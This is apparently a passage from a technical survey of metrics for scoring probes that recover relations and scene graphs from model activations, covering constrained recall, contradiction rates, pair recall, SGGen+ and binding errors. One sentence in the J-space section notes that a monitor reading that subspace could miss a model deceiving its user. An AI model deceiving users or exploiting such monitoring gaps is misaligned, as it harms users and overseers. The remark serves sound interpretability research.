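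| K | Chance with the constraint | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | .10 | .10 |
| 12 | .25 | .25 |
| 20 | .25 | .42 |
| 50 | .25 | 1.00 |

The two chance levels are the same until K reaches the number of ordered pairs. After that, constrained chance stays at $1/|P|$, where $|P|$ is the number of predicates, while unconstrained chance keeps rising. An average Visual Genome image has about 6,000 candidates, so chance at K = 100 is below 2% in both settings and vision papers can ignore it. Chance is higher on small scenes, so a probe's score on them needs to be reported with the chance level.

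Chance can also matter in photographs, as in the dataset of Lu and colleagues. One of their systems is close to a probe because it fits a linear model to the features of a fixed image network. Given the true objects, it had an R@100 of 7.1% with one predicate per pair. Yu and colleagues calculated that it reaches 37.2% if all 70 predicates count. Chance with the constraint is 1/70, or 1.4%. Yu and colleagues note that the images have too few objects for more than 50 pairs, so there are at most 3,500 candidates, and chance without the constraint is at least 2.9%. For an image with only ten pairs, it would be 14%. The features clearly contain more information about predicates than the 7.1% reflects, but some of the increase is due to chance.

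### What second guesses reveal

Removing the constraint can raise recall by admitting another true relation of the same pair, or by giving credit for a predicate that the system ranked second or lower when its first choice was wrong. In Visual Genome, wrong first choices account for most of the increase. The PredCls R@100 of MotifNet, the generator of Zellers and colleagues, rises from 67.1% to 88.3%, a gain of 21 points. Additional labels on the same pair can explain at most about five of those points, because few pairs have more than one label. At least 16 points must come from pairs where the labelled predicate was not the first choice.

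Many of these second guesses need no picture. Zellers and colleagues found that the most frequent predicate for a given pair of object labels is correct 70% of the time, and that the five most frequent include the correct one 97% of the time. They therefore scored a baseline that knows the labels and ignores the image when it chooses predicates. These are R@50 scores in PredCls, in percent:

| System | With the constraint | Without it |
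|---|---|---|
| Label frequencies only | 59.9 | 71.3 |
| Xu and colleagues' generator, rebuilt | 59.3 | 75.2 |
| MotifNet | 65.2 | 81.1 |

The rebuilt generator scores no better than label frequencies with the constraint but four points higher without it, so its lower-ranked predicates seem to contain some information that the labels do not.

Yu and colleagues found a clearer difference on combinations of subject, predicate and object that never occur in training. They compared a baseline that uses only label statistics with a network that uses only the image region around both objects. On the full test set, without the constraint, R@100 is 85.3% for the baseline and 83.2% for the network. On the unseen combinations, it is 18.2% for the baseline and 69.4% for the network. A high unconstrained score on familiar combinations is therefore weak evidence that a probe recovers relations from the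 image. Researchers can test whether it does by holding out some combinations from training.

Second guesses also help to explain the effect of giving rare predicates more weight in training. In the runs of Li, Chen and colleagues, this roughly doubled Motifs' constrained mR@50. *Semantic Diversity-aware Prototype-based Learning for Unbiased Scene Graph Generation* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2024) lists unconstrained scores for Motifs of 33.5% with such weighting and 32.8% without it at K = 50. At K = 100, the weighted version scores slightly lower. The implementations may differ, but the large contrast between the constrained and unconstrained results suggests that ordinary Motifs already ranked many rare predicates just below a common one, and that weighting mainly changed which came first.

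### The VCTree–PSGTR reversal

Removing the constraint does not always raise scores. Zellers and colleagues expected that it would, because a system then gets several guesses per pair, but extra predicates for one pair can push another pair's correct triplet out of the top K. When Lu and colleagues' full system had to detect the objects, its R@100 rose from 14.7% to 22.0% as $k$ went from 1 to 10, then fell to 21.5% at $k=70$.

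The effect of the constraint also differs between systems, and it can change their order. In SGBench's results on PSG, PSGTR has twice VCTree's mean recall with the constraint and slightly less without it:

| Trained generator | mR@50 | mNgR@50 |
|---|---|---|
| VCTree | 10.1 | 23.6 |
| PSGTR | 21.2 | 22.8 |

Lorenz, Pest and colleagues (2024), in *A Fair Ranking and New Model for Panoptic Scene Graph Generation*, found a flaw in the usual scoring of PSGTR and similar generators. These systems often output several nearly identical masks for one object. The old protocol treats each mask as a separate object and allows one predicate for each pair of masks, so a generator with two masks for a person gets two guesses at how that person relates to a chair, even though the constraint nominally applies. The scores therefore may not show that PSGTR is better at picking the first predicate and that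 VCTree has better second guesses.

In their corrected protocol, Lorenz and colleagues merge duplicate masks and combine the predictions for each pair before applying the constraint. This lowers mR@50 from 20.8% to 11.6% for PSGTR and from 37.6% to 18.3% for HiLo, which leads SGBench's table. They also altered the output of their own generator, DSFormer, to exploit the old protocol. Its score with the constraint rose from 30.7% to 50.1%, the same as its score without the constraint.

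SGBench's written matching rule leaves duplicates unmatched, so they should not raise the score. However, SGBench reports 21.2% for PSGTR, which is close to the 20.8% under the old protocol and far from the corrected 11.6%, so duplicates probably counted toward its score too.

After the correction, VCTree outscores PSGTR both with the constraint (17.6% to 11.6%) and without it (39.4% to 27.6%). But Lorenz and colleagues also gave VCTree a better segmentation model, which raised its constrained score from 10.2% to 17.6%. With its original masks, VCTree would be slightly behind PSGTR with the constraint. Without the constraint, its 23.6% from SGBench would also be below PSGTR's corrected 27.6%. This comparison mixes results from two papers, but it suggests that the reversal came mostly from duplicate masks and is weak evidence about the quality of second guesses.

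In SGBench's table, Pair-Net, PSGFormer and HiLo score lower without the constraint, contrary to what Zellers and colleagues expected. The correction also removes these exceptions, so that every generator scores higher without the constraint.

*DSFlash* (2026) reports that some recent methods still gain extra guesses from duplicate masks, and it adopts the corrected protocol. The same problem can occur with slot models. If a slot probe finds two copies of the cup and the matching accepts both, one copy can contribute "next to book" and the other "left of book". Merging the copies before choosing a predicate prevents this, as does one-to-one matching.

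### Arguments for and against removal

The main argument for removing the constraint is that several predicates can be true of a pair, but annotators usually write down only one. Yu and colleagues give the example of two people who are both "next to" and "near" each other. If the annotator chose "next to" and the system ranks "near" first, a correct description counts as an error under the constraint. In PSG, only about 3% of the relation annotations have several predicates for one pair, which Lorenz and colleagues take as a sign that annotators often chose one applicable label over another. Jeon and colleagues also prefer the unconstrained version of mean recall because several predicates can describe one pair.

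Near-synonyms in the label set are a less convincing reason to remove the constraint for a probe, because the researcher chooses the predicates and can merge "near" with "next to" before training. It is harder to avoid relations that differ in meaning but hold for the same pair of objects. The cup can be both next to the book and left of it, and a probe that recovers both relations should get credit for both.

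Recall does not penalize false triplets, so without the graph constraint a system can list "on", "under", "left of" and "next to" for every pair and find all the true relations if K is large enough. The constraint keeps only the top-ranked predicate for each pair, which spreads the K places over more pairs. This filtering is applied to the output before scoring and does not make the system's original predictions consistent.

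### Contradictions that constrained recall cannot register

In *Coupled Scene Graph Anticipation*, Zeno, Sisodia and colleagues (2026) prove that constrained recall cannot detect a large class of contradictions. They study trained systems that predict the relations between a person and nearby objects in future video frames. They use the Action Genome dataset, which has 26 predicates: three for attention, six for spatial position and 17 for contact. Each system receives the objects and their bounding boxes and predicts only the predicates.

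The constraint in this field is looser than the one for photographs. It keeps one predicate per group for each pair of objects, so a person can be both "in front of" a chair and "sitting on" it. Zeno and colleagues list seven pairs of predicates that exclude each other, such as "above" and "beneath", or "sitting on" and "standing on", and the two predicates in each pair belong to the same group.

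The proof takes two steps. For pair $i$ and group $g$, with confidences $\hat y_{i,u}$, the evaluation keeps only

$$\hat p_i^{\,g}=\arg\max_{u\in g}\hat y_{i,u}$$

Only the predicate with the highest confidence in each group therefore reaches the scoring step. All later computations, including R@K and mR@K, use only that predicate and its confidence from the group. If "sitting on" has a confidence of .80, raising "standing on" from .20 to .79 changes neither R@K nor mR@K.

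The same holds for the tabletop. If the confidence of "book under table" rose from .40 to .84, it would still score below "book on table", so constrained recall would stay the same at every K. Without the constraint, "book under table" would move up to fourth place and push "cup left of book" out of the top five, so ngR@5 would fall from 4/6 to 3/6. At K = 7, however, unconstrained recall would be 4/6 before and after the change. A contradictory triplet therefore lowers unconstrained recall only when it pushes a true triplet out of the top K.

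Zeno and colleagues measure contradictions directly. Their contradiction rate looks at each object pair and each group, takes the two highest-scoring predicates $u_1$ and $u_2$, and checks whether they exclude each other:

$$CR=\frac{100}{|I|}\sum_{(i,g)\in I}M_{u_1^{i,g}\,u_2^{i,g}}$$

$I$ contains every pairing of an object pair with the spatial or the contact group, and $M_{uv}$ is 1 if $u$ and $v$ exclude each other and 0 otherwise. If we treated the four predicates in the tabletop scene as one group, the book and the table would count as a contradiction because their top two predicates are "on" and "under". The cup and the book would not, because "next to" and "left of" are compatible.

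#### The controlled runs

To see how the two measures behave, Zeno and colleagues compared an existing system, SceneSayerODE, with their own CoupledSGA. SceneSayerODE predicts how each relation develops independently of the others, while CoupledSGA lets relations that share an object influence each other. They trained CoupledSGA with and without a penalty on high confidences for mutually exclusive predicates. The penalty was active only in the last two of four training epochs. The table gives means and standard deviations over three runs, in percent:

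| System | R@20 with the constraint | Contradiction rate |
|---|---|---|
| SceneSayerODE | 44.15 ± 0.51 | 54.40 ± 1.21 |
| CoupledSGA, no penalty | 42.21 ± 0.75 | 45.92 ± 1.44 |
| CoupledSGA, with penalty | 35.18 ± 1.10 | 4.07 ± 0.46 |

The penalty cut the contradiction rate by a factor of eleven and lowered recall by seven points. A paper that reported only constrained recall would show the lower recall but not the drop in contradictions.

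However, the loss of recall is real. In another comparison under the same training conditions, R@20 and R@50 were almost identical, because the constraint left so few triplets that nearly all fit into the top 20. If that also holds here, reordering the triplets can't explain the drop, so the penalty must have changed which predicate ranks first in each group, often for the worse.

The form of the penalty makes this plausible. It multiplies the confidences $\hat y_u$ and $\hat y_v$ of two excluded predicates and adds up the products, without using the true labels. Zeno and colleagues show that, if neither predicate appears in another rule, one training step on the penalty changes the gap between their raw scores by an amount proportional to

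$$\hat y_u\,\hat y_v\,(\hat y_u-\hat y_v)$$

The penalty widens the gap between the highest-scoring predicate and the others, whether or not that predicate is correct. "Not contacting" appears in three of the seven rules, so when all scores are equal, the penalty lowers its score the most. The researchers had expected the penalty to do little harm once the system ranked most excluded pairs correctly, but two epochs without the penalty were apparently not enough to reach that point.

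#### Limits of the evidence

The proof holds for any dataset, as long as the excluded predicates belong to the same group and the winner stays the same. The size of the trade-off is much less certain, because Zeno and colleagues used 600 training and 200 test videos, four epochs and a single consumer graphics card, and a longer run could change both columns of the table. They recommend reporting results without the constraint, but for these runs they give only the contradiction rate, not unconstrained recall, so it is unknown whether the penalised system also lost its correct second guesses.

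The drop in contradictions is also less surprising because the penalty and the contradiction rate use the same hand-written list of exclusions. A fairer test would leave some exclusions out of the penalty and check whether violations of those exclusions also became rarer.

With random scores, the top two predicates would exclude each other in 2 of 15 combinations in the spatial group and 5 of 136 in the contact group, or about 8.5% on average. SceneSayerODE's rate of 54% is far above that. One likely reason is that opposites such as "in front of" and "behind" are both common, so a system that cannot tell which one applies ranks both highly. The rate uses only ranks, so it counts confidences of .95 and .02 as a contradiction just as it counts .95 and .94. It therefore overstates how often a graph built with a sensible threshold would contain a contradiction. Zeno and colleagues also propose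 measuring the share of whole graphs without any contradiction, which is closer to what a user of the graph needs, but they do not report it.

### Softmax and sigmoid probes

What the two settings test depends on how the probe converts raw scores into confidences. Softmax confidences for one pair add up to 1, while confidences from independent sigmoids, one for each predicate, don't have to. The tabletop probe must use sigmoids, because its confidences for "cup next to book" and "cup left of book" add up to 1.5.

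With a softmax, constrained recall tests whether the labelled predicate scores highest for its pair. This suits predicates that exclude each other. If two predicates are true, they share the probability, and the higher-scoring one may simply be the one that annotators use more often. Removing the constraint lets both count, but makes the second-ranked predicate hard to interpret. Confidences of .5 for "next to" and .5 for "left of" could mean that both relations hold or could reflect uncertainty about which one does.

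With sigmoids, the confidences can distinguish these cases, since two true relations can both get .9. But if the "next to" probe tends to give higher confidences than the "left of" probe, the constraint keeps "next to" and drops "left of" whenever both relations hold, however well the "left of" probe separates its true pairs from false ones. A low constrained score may therefore reflect poor calibration, so it does not show that the activations lack the relation. Without the constraint, predictions from every sigmoid can count toward the score, although they are still ranked in a single list.

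Sigmoids also allow a stricter test for contradictions than ranks do. If two relations exclude each other, their true probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. "Book on table" (.85) and "book under table" (.40) add up to 1.25, which is incoherent. A softmax always passes this test for two predicates of one pair because its probabilities sum to 1, so a high contradiction rate for a softmax probe shows only that the probe splits its probability between opposites.

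The test also applies across ordered pairs, which neither the graph constraint nor the contradiction rate covers. The confidences for "cup left of book" (.70) and "book left of cup" (.30) add up to exactly 1, so they are coherent. The recovered graph contains a contradiction only because the cut-off was low enough to admit both triplets.

When the probe is given the true objects and K is at least the number of ordered pairs, constrained recall is the share of true relations whose predicate ranks first for its pair, and its chance level is $1/|P|$. If the probe has to find the objects, the score also depends on object detection, and if K is smaller, it also depends on how the probe ranks the pairs.

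Unconstrained recall supports the weaker claim that a relation can be decoded as one of several candidates, and only to the extent that recall exceeds chance at the same K. For the linear model on fixed features, recall of 37.2% without the constraint is some evidence that the features contain information about predicates. Recall of 7.1% with the constraint shows that this model seldom picks the right predicate. A high unconstrained score does not establish that the activations determine one consistent scene, because the same list may contain each relation along with its opposite.

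## Partial credit for partly correct triplets and graphs

Recall gives a triplet full credit or none. A probe that recovers "cup under table" instead of "cup on table" scores zero for that triplet, the same as a probe that finds neither object. Exact match is stricter, since one wrong colour makes the whole graph wrong. Scores between these extremes differ mainly in the unit they give credit for. The table lists seven units, with scores for the tabletop probe's first five triplets without the graph constraint.

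| Unit | What has to be right | Tabletop score |
|---|---|---|
| object | class and location | 3/4 |
| attribute | the object and its colour | 2/4 |
| pair | both objects, and that the first has some relation to the second | 3/5 |
| predicate | the locations of both objects and the relation's label | 4/6 |
| triplet | both objects and the relation's label | 4/6 |
| entity | one object's class, colour and all its relations | 1/4 |
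| graph | everything | 0/1 |

Only the cup has all its facts correct. If an entity's facts included only the relations in which it is the subject, the table would also count as correct, and the entity score would be 2/4.

### Pair recall and predicate rank

To get a triplet right, a probe has to find a related pair and then choose the predicate. Pair recall (PR@K), which comes from *Pair then Relation* (2023), scores the first step alone. It removes the predicates from the true triplets and from the top K recovered triplets, which leaves two sets of ordered pairs, $B'$ and $A'_K$:

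$$PR@K=\frac{|A'_K\cap B'|}{|B'|}$$

The true tabletop graph has five related pairs. The probe's first five triplets contain three of them, and the other two pairs involve the missing lamp, so PR@5 is 3/5. It would still be 3/5 if the probe had labelled every relation "under".

On the PSG photographs, *Pair then Relation* reports these scores for trained generators, in percent:

| Trained generator | PR@20 | R@20 |
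|---|---|---|
| PSGFormer | 26.6 | 18.0 |
| GPS-Net | 34.3 | 17.8 |
| Motifs | 36.7 | 20.0 |
| VCTree | 37.2 | 20.6 |
| Pair-Net | 52.7 | 29.6 |

The segmentation model Mask2Former locates the subject in 95% of the labelled triplets, so missed objects cannot explain most of the low pair recall. The paper concludes that finding the related pairs is the bottleneck, citing the strong correlation between the two columns. Some correlation is inevitable, because a correct triplet always contains a correct pair.

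Pair recall is less useful for probes on generated scenes. If a program labels every ordered pair with a spatial relation, there are no unrelated pairs for the probe to rule out. On photographs, high pair recall may partly reflect the annotators' habits.

Lorenz and colleagues introduced predicate rank (PRank) for the second step. For each pair, they sort the predicates by confidence and record the true predicate's position, counting from 0. They average these positions for each predicate, then average the results across predicates, so 0 is the best score. In the tabletop example, the two recovered "on" triplets and the "next to" triplet have rank 0, while "cup left of book" has rank 1 because "next to" comes first. PRank is therefore $(0+1+0)/3\approx0.33$. Even a perfect probe could not reach 0 in this example, because two predicates are true of the cup and the book and only one can come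 first.

Random guessing gives an average rank of $(|P|-1)/2$, which is 1.5 for the tabletop's four predicates and 27.5 for the 56 in PSG. The trained generators score between 1.4 and 3.7. Pair-Net has the highest PR@50, at 60.9%, and a PRank of 1.9. PSGTR finds only 49.2% of the pairs but has a better PRank of 1.4.

PRank skips every true triplet that is missing from the output, so the lamp does not affect the score. The published pseudocode also skips a true triplet if both objects have a match but the probe did not list the true predicate. Cutting the tabletop list after the fourth triplet would remove "cup left of book" and improve PRank from 0.33 to 0. A probe that lists one predicate per pair gets a perfect score if at least one prediction is correct. PRank is therefore only suitable for comparing probes that rank all predicates for every pair.

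### SGGen+

Yang, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Graph R-CNN for Scene Graph Generation*, combined several units in one score. They describe a generator that mistakes a boy for a man but correctly finds that he is standing behind a fire hydrant, near a car and wearing a sweater. Triplet recall counts all three relations as missed. Their metric, SGGen+, is

$$\frac{C(O)+C(P)+C(T)}{N}$$

where $C(O)$ is the number of objects with the right class and location, $C(T)$ is the number of correct triplets, and $N$ is the number of objects, predicates and relationships in the true graph. $C(P)$ counts predicates that are correct and link two correctly located objects, even if the objects have the wrong class.

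For the tabletop, $N=4+6+6=16$. The probe finds three objects, and its first five triplets without the graph constraint contain four correct predicates and four correct triplets, so SGGen+ is 11/16. With the constraint it is 9/16, because "cup left of book" is removed from both counts. If cup2 overlaps the true cup well enough, a program that counts recovered predicates would credit "cup2 on table" even though it has already credited the same relation for the cup. Counting each true predicate at most once prevents this.

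Suppose the probe had located the table exactly but labelled it "desk". Unconstrained R@5 would fall from 4/6 to 2/6, while SGGen+ would fall only from 11/16 to 8/16, because all four predicates would still count. Counting those predicates requires a second matching that ignores class labels, since class-based matching would leave the desk unmatched.

Yang and colleagues tested both metrics by giving random wrong labels to objects in true graphs:

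| Share of all objects mislabelled | Triplet recall | SGGen+ |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 62.2 | 80.1 |
| 50% | 24.2 | 56.6 |
| 100% | 0.0 | 22.8 |

Triplet recall is roughly proportional to the square of the share of object labels that are correct, because a triplet counts only if both of its objects are labelled correctly. It also leaves out objects with no labelled relation, which make up half of the objects in Visual Genome. Mislabelling all of these objects leaves triplet recall at 100% but lowers SGGen+ to 76.8%.

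The weights in SGGen+ have little justification. A correct relation counts twice, as a predicate and as a triplet. In an average Visual Genome image, objects make up 48% of the entries, so a generator that found every object but no relations would score about 0.48.

SGGen+ compresses the differences between models in the published results. With the same object detector, Graph R-CNN has an R@50 of 11.4% and the generator of Xu and colleagues has 6.4%, a relative lead of 78%. Their SGGen+ scores are 28.5% and 25.6%, a relative lead of 11%. The label-frequency baseline of Zellers and colleagues scores 26.4% on SGGen+, higher than Xu and colleagues' generator. For a probe, the three counts are more informative separately than as a sum.

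The equation also differs slightly from the description. Yang and colleagues write that the metric includes object-attribute pairs where a dataset has them, but the equation has no term for these pairs. Adding the four colours to the tabletop score would give 13/20.

### Entity and state exact match on BART and T5

Some probing studies score all the facts about an entity together. An early example is *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, in which Li, Nye and Andreas probed the encoders of BART (139 million parameters) and T5 (220 million). Their entity exact match score is the share of entities, or pairs of entities, for which the probe gets every proposition right. Their state exact match score is the share of whole situations for which the probe gets every proposition right.

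#### Datasets and probe

The first dataset, Alchemy, describes beakers of coloured liquid. In *Simpler Context-Dependent Logical Forms via Model Projections*, Long, Pasupat and Liang (2016) generated sequences of states in which someone pours, drains or mixes the liquids, and paid crowd workers to describe each change. Each sequence has five instructions, and many depend on earlier ones, such as "throw the rest out". Li, Nye and Andreas put a description of the beakers' initial contents before the instructions and fine-tuned the models to predict the next instruction. They then froze the encoder and trained the probe.

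The probe has three parts. The first turns a proposition into a sentence, such as "the third beaker has 2 red", and averages the encoder's activations for it. The second averages the activations of the tokens that described the same beaker at the start of the text. These activations can contain information about later changes because the encoders process text in both directions. The third applies a linear map to this second average and selects the proposition whose own average has the largest dot product with the result, so the probe outputs exactly one amount and colour per beaker.

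The second dataset consists of transcripts from TextWorld, a generator of text-based games with rooms, containers and doors. The propositions cover properties, such as whether a chest is open, and relations, such as whether a key is in a drawer. Each is true, false or unknown, since the player may not have seen every room. For a relation, the probe averages the activations of all mentions of both objects. The "unknown" labels are estimates from another trained model, so some measured errors may be errors in the labels.

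#### Results

All scores are in percent:

| Readout | Alchemy: entity | Alchemy: state | TextWorld: entity | TextWorld: state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 75.0 | 7.6 | 95.2 | 48.7 |
| T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| BART, not fine-tuned | 69.3 | 1.1 | 91.1 | 23.2 |
| T5, not fine-tuned | 74.1 | 4.3 | 94.3 | 38.9 |
| fine-tuned without pretraining | 62.8 | 1.5 | 81.2 | 14.4 |
| randomly initialised model | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
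| always "no change" | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| most frequent answer, no language model | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

On Alchemy, BART's entity score is only ten points above that of a randomly initialised model. Most beakers keep their initial contents, which are written in the tokens the probe reads, so copying them scores 62.7%. On the beakers that did change, the BART probe is right 55.4% of the time, while copying is always wrong. Averaging over all beakers hides most of that advantage, but state exact match shows it because every instruction changes something, so a readout that only copies cannot get a whole state right.

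Scoring by entity or by whole state can also change which baseline does better. On TextWorld, guessing the most frequent answer beats the randomly initialised model by seven points when scored by entity, but when scored by state it gets 1.8% and the randomly initialised model gets 11.3%. Many facts are nearly the same in every game, so the most frequent answer is often right for a single entity, but it rarely gets a whole state right because nearly every game differs from the typical one somewhere.

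The state score on TextWorld mainly measures how well the probe recovers relations. The BART probe gets all properties right in 94.5% of situations, all relations right in 49.6%, and everything right in 48.7%. It mislabels 11.8% of propositions about compass directions between rooms and 6.2% of those about one thing being on another, but only 0.04% of those about something being open.

#### Accumulated errors or a missing joint state

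A state score of 7.6% could suggest that BART represents the beakers one by one but has no representation of the whole scene. Independent errors would also give a low score, however. According to the paper's error analysis, there are seven beakers. If the probe got each right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it would get the whole state right with probability $p^7$:

| Readout | Entity score | $p^7$ | Actual state score |
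|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 75.5 | 14.0 | 14.3 |
| BART | 75.0 | 13.3 | 7.6 |
| randomly initialised model | 64.9 | 4.8 | 0.4 |
| always "no change" | 62.7 | 3.8 | 0.0 |

T5's state score is almost exactly what independent errors would give. BART's is lower, apparently because its errors are concentrated on beakers that changed. The "no change" readout in the last row is wrong only on changed beakers, and every state contains at least one. The BART probe is less extreme, with an error rate of 44.6% on changed beakers and 13.3% on the rest. With an average of 2.6 changed beakers out of seven, these rates predict a state score of about 11%.

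The number of instructions has the opposite effect. The BART probe's error rate rises from 11.3% of beakers after one instruction to 33.4% after four, so short texts contribute many fully correct states. Averaging $p^7$ over the four lengths gives about 18%, so $p^7$ is only a rough guide. BART's score is below all of these predictions, which suggests that the probe almost always misses certain facts, such as the effect of a particular instruction. The low score is not evidence that a joint representation is missing, because the probe reads each beaker separately and does not test for one.

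The type of readout has a larger effect. A BART decoder trained to write out the final state from the same encodings got 53.5% of states completely right, while the linear probe got 7.6%. The encodings therefore determine many more states than the linear probe can read. The same decoder scored 0% with a randomly initialised encoder, so the trained encodings are necessary. But a trained decoder may work out part of the state itself from the instructions, so these results do not show that the encoder had already computed it.

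Li, Nye and Andreas also changed the encodings to test whether the models use them. In a text where one beaker ends up empty, they replaced a second beaker's encoding with its encoding from a text where it is empty. After the swap, 57.7% of BART's generated instructions and 75.4% of T5's were consistent with both beakers being empty, up from 20.4% and 37.9%. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) reports contrary results from a test based on the model's own predictions. The swap is some evidence that the models use the encodings, but it covers only emptied beakers in template text.

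*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* tests more directly for a joint state, using newer decoder-only models. Its global probes mostly failed to find one. A third set of probes on the same vector, which only had to tell whether the text mentions an object, was highly accurate. The paper concludes that the vector contains some information about the whole text, "but not organized by box".

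### Binding errors

A readout can find every object, colour and predicate in a scene and still connect them wrongly. Suppose a probe recovers the tabletop graph perfectly, except that it makes the cup blue and the book red and turns "cup left of book" into "book left of cup". The scores then depend on whether the metric checks the connections:

| Score | Value |
|---|---|
| classes, colours and predicates as unordered lists | 14/14 |
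| pair recall over all triplets | 5/5 |
| SGGen+ | 14/16 |
| triplets | 5/6 |
| colours of the right objects | 2/4 |
| entities with every fact right | 2/4 |
| whole graph | 0/1 |

The unordered lists match exactly, so any score computed from them misses both errors. Pair recall misses the reversed relation because "cup next to book" already covers that pair, and SGGen+ as defined does not score colours.

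Colour accuracy falls to 2/4, but it would also be 2/4 if the probe had called the cup green and the book yellow. Those would be recognition errors, since neither colour occurs in the scene. To distinguish recognition errors from binding errors, a researcher can take only the values that the probe read correctly and count how many it attached to the right object. Here the probe read all four colours correctly but attached only two to the right objects, so both errors are binding errors.

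World knowledge can hide binding errors. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which a nurse lives in Singapore, a CEO lives in Canada, and the person in Canada is female. A readout that attaches "female" to the nurse because of a stereotype would be wrong here but look accurate on texts that follow the stereotype.

Where a probe reads from does not guarantee binding either. In Alchemy, a beaker's contents can be read well only from the tokens that describe that beaker. But in TextWorld, when Li, Nye and Andreas read each entity's facts from mentions of a randomly chosen other entity, T5's entity score fell only from 94.6% to 93.2%. A high entity score in TextWorld therefore does not show that the model stores facts with the entity they belong to.

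#### Roles in a verbalisable subspace

*A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) tests binding with sentences that put the same people in opposite roles, such as a doctor treating a nurse and a nurse treating a doctor. It uses 2,400 sentences per model, with active, passive and other constructions, and varies the order of the two people so that position alone does not reveal the role. Both versions give the same list of concepts, so only a readout that binds people to roles can do better than chance.

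They compared the full activations of three language models with a small part of them called the J-space. For each word in the vocabulary, a method called the J-lens finds the direction that on average makes the model more likely to produce that word. The J-space component of an activation combines the 16 directions that fit it best, so people can read it as a list of words. A linear probe then predicted whether a given person was the one acting:

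| Probe input | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| full activation | .989 | .975 | .978 |
| activation without its J-space part | .984 | .949 | .974 |
| random subspace of the same size | .643 | .589 | .590 |
| J-space | .587 | .573 | .574 |

Chance is 0.5. The models clearly encode who did what, but hardly any of that information is in the J-space, which does slightly worse than a random subspace. A monitor that reads the J-space could therefore miss the difference between a model deceiving a user and a user deceiving a model.

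The high scores show only that the probe learned to separate roles for the pairs of people it was trained on. When Dawlah and colleagues tested it on a new pair, accuracy at the end of the sentence fell to 0.283 for the full activation, well below chance. They attribute this to the probing set-up, but whatever the cause, the probe did not find a general direction for "the one who acts". It is also unclear how well the J-space lists the concepts in these sentences, since the strongest directions included tokenizer noise and grammatical terms such as "noun".

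The causal tests gave mixed results. Removing the ten most active J-space directions at the person's token lowered role accuracy in Gemma-3-27B-IT from 99.0% to 74.0%, but the model could still recall which people the sentence mentioned. Neither of the other two models showed damage specific to binding. Pushing activations along a fitted role direction moved the binding score no more than control pushes did. This null result is weak evidence, because the check on whether such edits were strong enough failed on all three models.

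### Object and relation scores in a vision-language model

If a researcher pools objects and relations in one score, strong object recognition can hide weak relations. Geetha, Rakhmasari and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Relational Reasoning in VLMs*, a student project at ETH Zurich, gave Qwen3-VL-4B multiple-choice questions about generated images with two to five coloured shapes. Some images also had arrows between shapes. These are the accuracies of the model's answers, in percent:

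| Question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| number of shapes | 96.7 |
| presence of a shape | 80.6 |
| presence of a colour | 96.8 |
| presence of a coloured shape | 99.5 |
| which shapes an arrow connects | 51.2 |
| where a given arrow points | 92.1 |
| relative position, no arrow | 61.8 |

The first four questions average 93%. The last three, which ask about relations, average 68%, but that average is misleading because the model is good at one relation and poor at the other two. Wording may explain part of this difference, since the question about an arrow's direction names both shapes and the question about connections names neither.

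Geetha and colleagues also trained probes at each layer, and the results partly reversed the order. The existence of arrows was comparatively easy to read, but accuracy on their direction was close to chance at every layer. The two results are compatible because the probes read attention maps averaged over heads and generation steps. These maps show where the model attends but may lose the information it extracts there, so chance-level accuracy is not evidence that the activations lack the arrows' direction.

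For coloured shapes, the probes were fairly good at confirming combinations that were present but consistently poor at rejecting absent ones. Weak binding of colour to shape would produce this pattern, since an image with a green circle and a red square contains both parts of "green square". So would a probe that answers "present" too often. Comparing rejection accuracy between images that contain both parts but not the combination and images that contain neither part would separate the two explanations.

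### Credit for synonyms and near-misses

Strict label comparison can reject correct answers. Cong, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *SPAN*, show a street scene for which a generated graph has an R@50 of only 0.20, although they judge its relations to be correct. SPICE solves part of this problem by accepting synonyms. A more lenient metric can give partial credit for any similar predicate:

$$R_{sim}=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(s,p,o)\in B}\ \max_{p':\,(s,p',o)\in A}\mathrm{sim}(p,p')$$

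Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is a similarity between 0 and 1, and a true triplet gets 0 if the probe recovered no relation for its pair. If $\mathrm{sim}$ is 1 for identical labels and 0 otherwise, the formula gives ordinary recall.

The score depends heavily on where the similarities come from. Word embeddings are a common source, but they tend to place opposites such as "left of" and "right of" close together because these occur in similar sentences. If "on" and "under" had a similarity of 0.7, a probe that predicted "under" for every "on" relation would still get 70% of the credit for those relations. Taking the maximum similarity also rewards a probe for listing several predicates per pair, since only the closest one counts.

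Logical relations between labels are a safer basis for partial credit. Synonyms can get full credit and mutually exclusive predicates none. If the true label is "standing on" and the probe recovers "on", the answer is correct but less specific, so partial credit is reasonable. If the true label is "on" and the probe recovers "standing on", the probe has added a detail that the label does not confirm, and in photographs that detail may or may not be true. A symmetric similarity measure treats these two cases alike. Setting relabelling costs in graph edit distance also involves deciding whether to treat them differently.

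Cong and colleagues avoid comparing labels altogether. They trained one network to encode scene graphs and another to encode images, so that a graph and its own image get similar vectors. Their metric, R-Precision, is the share of graphs that pick out the right image from K candidates. The scores below are for Visual Genome with 100 candidates and graphs without object locations, in percent:

| Graph used as the query | R-Precision |
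|---|---|
| true graph | 58.0 |
| true graph, without encoding which edge joins which nodes | 47.8 |
| nodes only | 46.4 |
| predicates only | 1.8 |
| graph from Motifs | 54.9 |
| graph from FGPL, a generator adjusted for rare predicates | 75.6 |

Chance is 1%, so predicates alone are almost useless for retrieval, while a list of objects achieves most of the full graph's score. Adding the predicates without specifying which nodes each edge joins raises the score by only 1.4 points. Including the connections adds another ten points, but a graph with serious binding errors could still retrieve the right image most of the time.

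FGPL's graphs also score 17.6 points higher than the true graphs. Cong and colleagues suggest that the annotations are noisy and that some true graphs contain only one or two relations, so a generator that adds more detail makes the image easier to find. This criticism of the annotations is fair, but a probe could still recover the true graph exactly and score lower than one that adds plausible extras. R-Precision measures how well a graph identifies its image, which is useful for search but only loosely related to how many of the listed relations are right.

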